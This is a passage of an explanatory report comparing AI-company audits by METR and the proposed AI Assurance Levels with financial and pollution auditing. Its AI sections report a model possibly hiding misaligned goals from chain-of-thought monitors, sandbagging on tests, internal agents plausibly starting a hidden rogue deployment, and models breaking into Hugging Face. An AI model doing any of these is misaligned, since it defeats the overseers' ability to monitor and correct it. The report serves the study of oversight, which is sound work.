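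METR assessed whether the report's argument was sound, whereas a compliance reviewer would have checked whether the company produced the report on time and the right people approved it. Anthropic argued mainly that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It then applied these claims to nine routes to harm, such as poisoning the training data of future models.

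METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took almost ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. METR saw the full report, the internal team's review, samples from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its thresholds. It could ask staff questions in writing and on calls. Anthropic also let METR discuss Opus 4 with Apollo Research, which had tested an early version.

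METR agreed that the risk was low. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Anthropic argued that a model planning a complex deception would have to reason about it there, where monitors could read it. METR thought that Opus 4 might have learned, almost by instinct, to leave its misaligned goals out of that text, so the monitors would find nothing. It considered this unlikely because the model's abilities were so limited, a reason that would be weaker for a more capable model.

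The review also led Anthropic to correct a factual error. METR had sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that it had not penalised the model during training for writing down deceptive thoughts. Such penalties could teach a model to hide those thoughts without giving them up. Anthropic first replied that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. People who read only the public version would have been unlikely to prompt this correction, because they would not have seen Anthropic's first answer.

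Anthropic addressed many of METR's other criticisms. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of which were new.

METR still had to trust much of what Anthropic told it. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, in case those answers were misleading. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but by the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account matched the checklist. One interview gives little protection against a company that set out to mislead its reviewer. The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage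 and colleagues reserve their highest rating for checks that could detect such deception.

Anthropic (2025) withheld some passages from the public report because they could aid misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. METR read these passages and judged that Anthropic had good reason to withhold them. At METR's request, Anthropic summarised the redacted information that mattered most to the argument. Anthropic had the right to check METR's review for confidential material before publication, but made no changes.

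### Later reviews and harder disagreements

By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that its assessments had become more subjective than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and two weeks later it rewrote its policy to require regular risk reports and drop the promise to pause.

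METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March, with access to the unredacted text. It published both reviews on 12 March. At that time, it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version. In its review of that version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places.

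METR was much more critical of a section in Anthropic's first regular risk report, also from February. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) published the original review and an updated version in May, and again expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

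METR's criticism does not show that the risk was high, because a weak argument can still have a true conclusion. But a compliance review could have missed the weak argument, because Anthropic might have published the report on schedule, with every signature its policy requires, without adequately supporting its conclusion.

METR reviewed two sections of the next risk report, from August 2026, with very different levels of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the section on misalignment, in which Anthropic makes eight main claims over more than 60 pages. The reviewers relied only on the internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to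 the company's comments but did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic gave METR the private version of its risk report and extensive other non-public data so that it could review the section on automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time."

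Disagreements like this matter because some of Anthropic's duties depend on its own view of its models. Under the July policy, it must obtain a full outside review only if it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out information important for judging the risk. Anthropic would then give outside reviewers all sections of the report, with almost nothing removed, and ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewers would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what they liked, including criticism of Anthropic. The company may also commission reviews in other cases. It calls the practice an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

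Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer for a full review, and it has been able to request a review even when the policy does not otherwise require one. It had not yet used that power when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* came out, after the August risk report. These powers make the chief executive's opinion less decisive, but the Trust is still one of the company's own oversight bodies.

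METR's extensive access in the autumn came with limits on what it could publish. Alongside its November review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe the ones that affected its conclusions. The study included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

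Readers of that study have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about what it meant. Anthropic had removed nothing from the lightweight review in October, but those reviewers had seen only the report. Greater access can make a reviewer better informed without making the reviewer's work easier for others to check.

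### Unreleased models at four companies

In the first half of 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine whether people might lose control of the AI agents working inside the companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on negotiating the agreements, adds that METR reviewed the companies' control measures and prepared a private report on each company. METR published its joint findings in May as the Frontier Risk Report.

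METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. No single company had commissioned the exercise to support its own risk report, though each had to agree to take part. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face two months after METR published its findings. The break-in made the general concern look reasonable, although it differed from the hidden deployment METR had described. METR had no power to make the companies act on its warning.

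METR needs the companies' cooperation, although it does not depend on them for fees as an accounting firm depends on its clients. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model under an unpaid agreement that gave it ten business days of access. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. Companies also give METR access to their models and free use of them for its wider research, and a company that disliked a review could offer less the next time.

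Anthropic's policy is meant to guard against this kind of pressure. For a full review, it rules out organisations with a financial stake in the company, and people who have a financial stake in it or close personal ties to its staff. Under the policy, the reviewer's revenue, reputation and success should not depend entirely on continuing to work with Anthropic and similar companies. METR published its criticism of the February report even though it needed Anthropic's cooperation for later work, which is some evidence that it can be candid.

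### Review after an incident

In August 2026, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the events surrounding the Hugging Face break-in. An investigator can study what models actually did in an incident if the company has kept the records and will share them, whereas the reviewer of a risk report has to judge what a model might do, often from indirect evidence. METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the data it first received had gaps, and OpenAI invited it back twice to examine more and run further experiments. The extra visits made the investigation more thorough, but they required OpenAI's agreement.

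## How a financial audit works and how it has failed

The financial auditor of a US-listed company depends less on the company's goodwill than METR did at OpenAI. The law requires the company to commission an annual audit, and the auditor follows standards that neither of them wrote. A regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditor's work and can impose penalties. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to answer to a similar body. But the company still pays its financial auditor, and auditors have approved the accounts of companies that were hiding enormous frauds.

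### From the company's figures to the auditor's opinion

Suppose a company that makes pumps reports annual sales of $200 million, a pre-tax profit of $10 million and $15 million in the bank. Its managers prepare and are responsible for these figures, and the auditor is responsible for giving an opinion on them. Each figure contains several claims that the auditor can check separately. By reporting sales of $200 million, the managers claim that the sales took place, that they belong to that year, that the amounts are right and that the total leaves nothing out.

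The auditor compares these claims with accounting standards, the rules on how a company must report its business. (Auditing standards are separate rules on how the auditor must do the checking.) If the pump maker's customers take control of a pump on delivery, a pump that leaves the factory on 30 December and arrives on 3 January counts towards next year's sales, and managers can't choose a different rule to increase December's sales.

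The auditor also has to decide how large an error would matter. The PCAOB's standard on materiality, *AS 2105*, uses a test from the US Supreme Court, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information". The auditor must turn this into a specific amount of money. Many start from a rule of thumb of about 5% of pre-tax profit, which would be $500,000 for the pump maker. The auditor then sets a lower limit for each account, perhaps $300,000, because several smaller errors could add up to a material one. Some small sums matter because of what they are, such as a payment to a director's relative. According to the standard, auditors can't ordinarily design tests to find errors that matter only for reasons of this kind.

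The auditor next tests the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep its records accurate. The pump maker's software might be set to record a sale only after a clerk has matched the invoice to a signed delivery note. The auditor considers whether this control would work, then checks a sample of sales from across the year to see whether staff followed it. In an example in the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on sampling, the auditor can tolerate a control failing 5% of the time. The auditor may accept the control if a sample of 60 items contains no failures, but two or more may be too many. A failure does not always mean a wrong figure, since a clerk may forget to sign for a sale that happened. Some controls leave no written record, such as having different people approve and make payments, so the auditor has to ask questions and watch people work.

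The auditor then tests the figures themselves. The auditor can compare them with other data, such as last year's sales or the number of pumps the factory made. The auditor can also trace individual sales back to orders, delivery notes and payments, or ask customers and banks to confirm amounts directly. Auditors usually examine the largest items one by one and sample the rest. If they find errors in the sample, they estimate the total error. In one PCAOB example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. Since the sample is a twentieth of the items, the projected overstatement is $60,000.

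The starting point for a sample matters too. Checking recorded sales, however many, won't reveal a sale that the company left out. To find missing sales, the auditor has to start from the delivery notes and look for each delivery in the accounts. To find unrecorded unpaid bills, the auditor can look at what the company paid after the year ended.

Finally, the auditor asks the company to correct any material errors and issues an opinion. A clean opinion states that the accounts present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting standards. It does not mean that the pump maker is well run or that its shares are a good buy. If there is a problem in one area, the auditor can give a qualified opinion, which makes an exception for that area. An adverse opinion means that the accounts as a whole are not fair. An auditor who could not get enough evidence can decline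 to give an opinion.

### Two levels of assurance, and the problem of fraud

A full audit provides reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* page describes as a high level of assurance. Listed companies also publish quarterly accounts, which the auditor usually checks in a shorter review that provides only limited assurance. In a review, the auditor mainly questions managers and looks for figures that seem out of line. The auditor then concludes only that they are not aware of any material changes that the accounts need.

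If the pump maker's sales jumped by 30% in December, a reviewer might ask the finance director why and accept that the company had won a large new customer, as long as this fitted everything else the reviewer knew. A full auditor would want to see the contract and the delivery notes, and might write to the customer.

The auditor's duty covers both error and fraud. The two differ mainly in intent, according to *AU Section 312*, an older PCAOB standard. A clerk who mistakenly types $90,000 instead of $9,000 has made an error, while a sales manager who does the same to earn a bonus has committed fraud. The accounts are wrong by the same amount, but the manager will probably also forge an order to match. According to another older PCAOB standard, even a properly performed audit may miss a material fraud, because people can work together to hide it, falsify documents, or use their seniority to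 override controls that otherwise seem effective.

### The arithmetic of audit risk

In the PCAOB's *AS 1101*, audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that are materially wrong. Auditors often express it as a product of three other risks:

AR = IR × CR × DR

Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that a material misstatement would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk (CR) is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk (DR) is the chance that the auditor's own tests would then miss it. The auditor can only estimate the first two but can reduce detection risk by doing more work.

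Suppose the pump maker's auditor wants audit risk for the sales figure to be no more than 5%. The auditor puts inherent risk at 80%, because staff earn bonuses on sales, and control risk at 50%, because the controls seem likely to catch about half of any material misstatements. That leaves a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of a material misstatement before the auditor tests the figures. The highest acceptable detection risk is therefore:

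DR = 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, or 12.5%

The number of sales records the auditor must check to achieve this depends on how common the errors are. If 5% of the records are wrong, a record picked at random has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that a random sample of 41 records misses every error is therefore 0.95^41, or about 12.2%. With 40 records it would be 12.9%, which is slightly too high. The total number of records makes almost no difference unless it is very small, so 41 would be enough for a company with 5,000 sales or 500,000.

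Good controls reduce the number of records the auditor has to check. If control risk were 20%, detection risk could be as high as 31%, and 23 records would be enough. If the auditor placed no trust in the controls and set control risk at 100%, the sample would need 55 records. Other tests can also reduce the sample. In AS 2315, the PCAOB splits detection risk into the chance that broader checks, such as comparisons with last year's figures, miss the misstatement and the chance that the sample misses it. If the broader checks would catch half of the misstatements, the auditor in the original example could accept a 25% chance that the sample misses one and check 28 records.

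The model is less exact than it looks because its inputs are judgements. An auditor who wanted a smaller sample could rate the controls more optimistically. The PCAOB warns that the model is not a complete mathematical formula. Its version also assumes a negligible risk that the auditor will choose the wrong test or examine a bad record without noticing the problem.

Samples of this size also often miss rare problems. If only 1% of records were wrong, a sample of 41 would include none of the errors about 66% of the time, and the auditor would need 207 records to bring that chance back below 12.5%. If the pump maker had 10,000 sales and one of them was a large forgery, a random sample of 41 would include it about 0.4% of the time. This is one reason auditors examine the largest items individually, though they could still miss the forgery if it came with a convincing delivery note.

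### Who writes the accounting rules

A clean opinion would be worth little if the pump maker had written the rules for counting its own sales. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, describes how international accounting standards became more independent of the people who use them. Professional bodies of accountants set up the International Accounting Standards Committee in London in 1973. Gadinis writes that the committee was "a club" for a quarter of a century. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed.

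In 2001 a new standards board replaced the committee. Its members worked full time, gave up their positions at other firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, formed a monitoring board. Gadinis describes its only power as a veto over who sits on the standards board, though formally the monitoring board approves the foundation's trustees, who appoint the standards board's members.

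More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use these standards. The United States has its own Financial Accounting Standards Board, which has a similar design. The board had been writing American rules for almost three decades when Enron collapsed.

### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy company in Texas, exploited one of those rules. A company could keep a partnership's debts off its balance sheet if it did not control the partnership and outside investors had put in capital worth at least 3% of the partnership's assets. Enron used partnerships to hide debts and losses, and its finance chief ran some of them. At least one did not meet even the 3% test. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and filed for bankruptcy the next month.

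Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had given the company clean opinions throughout. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work, so a partner who confronted Enron's managers would have risked losing more than the audit fee.

Andersen already had good legal reasons to keep sound evidence and refuse doubtful opinions, because investors can sue an auditor over false accounts. If they bought newly issued securities, they don't have to prove that the auditor meant to deceive them, and the auditor has to show that it investigated with reasonable care to avoid liability. But this liability usually takes effect after investors have lost their money. While Enron was coming under investigation, Andersen staff destroyed documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but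 by then Andersen had lost its clients and effectively gone out of business.

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their company's accounts personally, and they can go to prison for up to 20 years if they wilfully certify false ones. Managers must assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the auditor must give a separate opinion on those controls. A company can therefore receive a bad opinion on its controls even if its accounts are correct.

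The act also tries to make auditors more independent. A committee of independent directors, rather than the executives, hires and oversees the auditor. The auditor may not sell services such as bookkeeping to a company it audits, and the partner in charge must hand the audit to someone else after five years. Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

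Before Sarbanes-Oxley, the US accounting profession largely wrote its own auditing standards and relied on audit firms to review one another. The act gave both jobs to the PCAOB for audits of listed companies and let it fine auditors and bar them from those audits. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget. The PCAOB gets its money from fees on listed companies and brokers ($306 million in the latest budget, according to Canadian Accountant), so it does not need to win business from the firms it inspects.

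### Wirecard and what the public expects

Germany had its own system of audit regulation when Wirecard, a payments company in the country's leading share index, failed in June 2020. The accounting firm EY had given it clean opinions for about a decade. That month EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet, existed. The money was supposed to be in two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents for the deposits were false. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

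The *Financial Times* began publishing evidence of suspicious accounting at Wirecard well before the company collapsed. It later reported that EY, Wirecard's auditor, for three years had not directly asked a bank in Singapore about large sums that Wirecard claimed to have there, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its duties, fined it €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed companies as audit clients for two years.

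Enron's accounts raised complicated questions about who controlled a partnership, but Wirecard's auditors needed to establish whether the money was in the bank, which is one of the simplest checks in auditing. Forged documents made this harder, but the standard defence against them is to write to the bank through a channel the client does not control.

After a failure like this, people ask why the auditor didn't find the fraud, and auditors often reply that they never promised to find every fraud. Accountants call this mismatch the expectation gap. *AS 1001*, a standard the PCAOB has since replaced, stated that auditors could obtain "reasonable, but not absolute" assurance that they had detected material misstatements. *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit*, by the audit firm Crowe, explains that a newly revised international standard asks auditors to respond more directly to the risk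 of fraud but does not turn every audit into a forensic investigation.

Auditors and their regulators can also disagree about what the duty is. In 2023 the PCAOB proposed to restate its basic standards and said that this would add no new requirements. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, argued that parts of the proposal would expand auditors' responsibilities and confuse investors about how much assurance they were getting (CAQ, 2023). This disagreement makes it hard to blame the expectation gap entirely on the public expecting too much. Some of the gap also comes from auditors doing less than existing standards require. The SEC statement *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* mentions recent shortcomings in auditors' work on fraud and warns auditors against concentrating on the risk of error and overlooking signs of fraud.

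### What PCAOB inspectors find

PCAOB inspections are the main public evidence of how often auditors fall short in this way. The PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly by risk and partly at random, and examine the evidence behind the opinions. The firm has 30 days to respond to a draft of the report and can ask the SEC to review the findings before the PCAOB publishes them. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay confidential if it fixes the problems within a year.

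The most serious findings about individual audits appear in Part I.A of the report. They mean the inspectors believe the firm issued its opinion without enough evidence. The client's accounts may still have been correct.

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates, which the PCAOB published in August 2026. The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding at the six largest US firms, by inspection year.

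| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors look for risky audits, so these rates don't measure how common bad audits are overall. The rates also vary widely from year to year. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* puts the Big Four's rate at 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, before it rose to 26%. Audit firms have argued privately that part of the rise came from inspectors flagging minor errors, according to a story on the accountancy site CAalley. Rates outside the Big Four can be much higher. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found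 faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025.

EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), Kramer calculates that the Big Four's rate would have been 14% to 17% if earlier trends had continued, and puts the odds of a fall from 20% to 8% by chance alone at 1 in 14,000. Better audits, more lenient inspectors or the selection of less risky audits for inspection could each have produced the fall.

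Kramer suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Penalties against auditors fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The PCAOB dated its four reports on the Big Four between 21 May and 22 July 2026, with EY's last. It had dated all of the previous year's reports on the same day. Kramer thinks the board may have removed some of its staff's findings after firms objected, but admits this is speculation about a confidential process.

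The law that keeps this process confidential also makes it hard for the PCAOB to rebut the suspicion. The CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) presents the falling rates as meaningful progress but cautions that inspections are not a comprehensive assessment. Investors cannot easily tell which account is right, so the value of the 8% figure depends on how much they trust the inspectors.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

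Inspectors review audits after they are finished, and the client still pays for them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when that changes, working with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. A court had required high-polluting plants there to commission a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its air and water pollution.

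The old system had safeguards similar to those in financial auditing. The regulator certified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, less than the usual cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

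The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, they randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

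Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of readings at these plants as above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

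The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they too reported far more violations at the plants that did not choose or pay them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of it came from cleaner water at the dirtiest plants, and there was no clear effect on air pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator rarely closed plants or cut off their power for small violations, but often did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit, so an honest report was most likely to bring penalties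 for the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings inflate the average effect, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts needed one another, because without repeat measurements auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and without random assignment they would still have a reason to please plants that might hire them again. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but they did not randomise that change. They also warn that auditors and their checkers might collude over a longer period.

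In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. According to J-PAL, the plants still pay for their audits, now at a fixed price, but software picks the auditor, so they can no longer choose a lenient one.

Copying this for company accounts would be harder, because a new financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, whereas a college team could repeat a pollution reading in a day. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest that financial auditors might need assignments of more than a year. They acknowledge that large audit firms have more of a reputation to protect than the small firms in Gujarat, but doubt that reputation is enough without regulation.

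## The proposal to audit frontier AI companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed auditing AI companies with many of the features of a financial audit, including written criteria, stated levels of assurance, independence rules and a body that inspects the auditors. They presented their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, as a long-term plan for a practice that did not yet exist. The paper has 48 authors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim. Several work at METR or Apollo Research, which could expect to carry out such audits. Two work at the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account. Dean Ball, who defended the open-endedness of California's law, is also an author, so people who support audits do not necessarily support detailed rules.

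Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. He then co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit that launched alongside the paper. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it a think tank and says it is "not trying to be the auditors exactly". Its staff plan to run pilot audits, build tools for auditors, develop detailed standards, and encourage insurers, large customers and governments to ask for audits. AVERI's donors include foundations, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former employees of AI companies, and none of them provides most of its money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models.

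### Why the auditor would examine the whole company

The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft or sabotage, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm.

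An auditor could examine one model carefully, reach a correct conclusion about it and still mislead people about the company as a whole. The paper calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways it can happen.

An auditor may look at the wrong model, a problem the paper calls "portfolio blindness". A developer has many models, including research versions, previews for partners, copies adapted for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The best-known model may also be the best behaved. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so an audit of the company's public products would have missed it.

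Configuration drift occurs when the company changes the system around a model after the audit, even if the model itself stays the same. Staff may connect the model to a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users' questions to a different model at busy times. The auditor can't vouch for the changed system because they tested it under the earlier settings.

Parts that look safe separately can also be dangerous together. A model might refuse to plan a cyberattack in an ordinary chat but help carry one out inside a program that divides the work into harmless-looking steps. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong filters and monitoring, so testing the model without them would overstate the danger.

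The last error is checking security at the wrong boundary. A company may protect its public service well, with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave the servers that hold its model weights exposed. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

To avoid these errors, the lead auditor would study the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models and systems. Hardware matters partly because training a model uses a lot of it, so records of how the company used its chips can reveal a model that nobody mentioned. Studying governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust a document, for example by showing who wrote it and what that person stood to gain.

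Much existing work is narrower. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, found that many audits use existing evaluation tools to gather evidence about components. Auditing a whole company requires more time, access and kinds of expertise. There is no accepted method for combining findings about a filter, a server room and a safety committee into one judgement of risk, and Brundage and colleagues call for research to develop one. They make a strong case that a check of one system can't support a conclusion about the company, but they have less evidence that an auditor could yet reach a sound conclusion by examining everything.

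### The four AI Assurance Levels

Financial auditors distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) divide the range of assurance into four levels, and the auditor takes less on trust at each higher level. The access and methods in the table are cumulative from left to right.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
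| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of the model, with filters on or off; its chain of thought; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of logs and training data; computing records; safety cases; decision records; past incidents; staff in several departments | All models and their weights; training data; cryptographically protected computing records; any system, process or decision; internal safety communications | Tamper-evident logs throughout the infrastructure; sites and staff at short notice; full access for several independently chosen audit teams |
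| Methods | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on the safeguards; document review; interviews with key staff | Repeating some of the company's tests; longer attacks on the safeguards; checking that the audited model is the one in use; comparing release checklists and escalation logs with policy | Automated monitoring of models, releases and computing; research on the models' internals; reviewing major decisions as they happen; assessing safety culture | Verification built into hardware; destructive tests of sample chips; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the verification system itself |
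| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs; material misstatements | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards |
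| Can miss | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware | Completely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
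| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Achievable, with early pilots done | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with prompt investment | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with prompt investment |

Suppose a company says that it tested whether its new model could help with cyberattacks, found that it helped little, and has no more capable model in house. At AAL-1, the auditor would test the model directly but rely on the company's word for most of the rest. The auditor might conclude only that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

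An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's tests, look for sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on a test), and confirm that customers were using the model the company had tested. The auditor would still assume that the sampled records were typical and that nobody was hiding another model.

At AAL-3, the auditor would try to rule out a hidden model through compute accounting, which is similar to checking a company's books against its bank statements. A company with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days to account for in a 90-day quarter. If its logs cover 8.1 million, the missing 900,000 equal 20,000 chips running for 45 days, and the auditor would want to know what the company used that time for.

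An AAL-4 auditor would also consider whether the company had forged the logs. For this level, Brundage and colleagues drew on arms control, in which each side assumes the other may cheat. They think the United States and China might need such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

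### Whether AAL-2 arrived on time

The forecast that AAL-2 would be ready by early to mid-2026 depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. METR's pilot at four companies came closest to this level. METR had deep access, but it examined only one risk, the loss of control over internal AI agents. Its reports on the individual companies are private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the AAL-2 work it completed at any of them.

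METR's other reviews in 2026 were narrower. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on Anthropic's own information and was closer to AAL-1. Its autumn work at Anthropic focused mostly on automated research.

Standard methods did not arrive in time. In mid-September, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit involves. The forecast was about half right. Companies were willing to grant much of the access that AAL-2 requires, but no review published by November appears to combine that access with the breadth and repeat testing of a full AAL-2 audit. The forecast was about feasibility, however, and such an audit may have been feasible even if no company agreed to one.

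### What an audit would require

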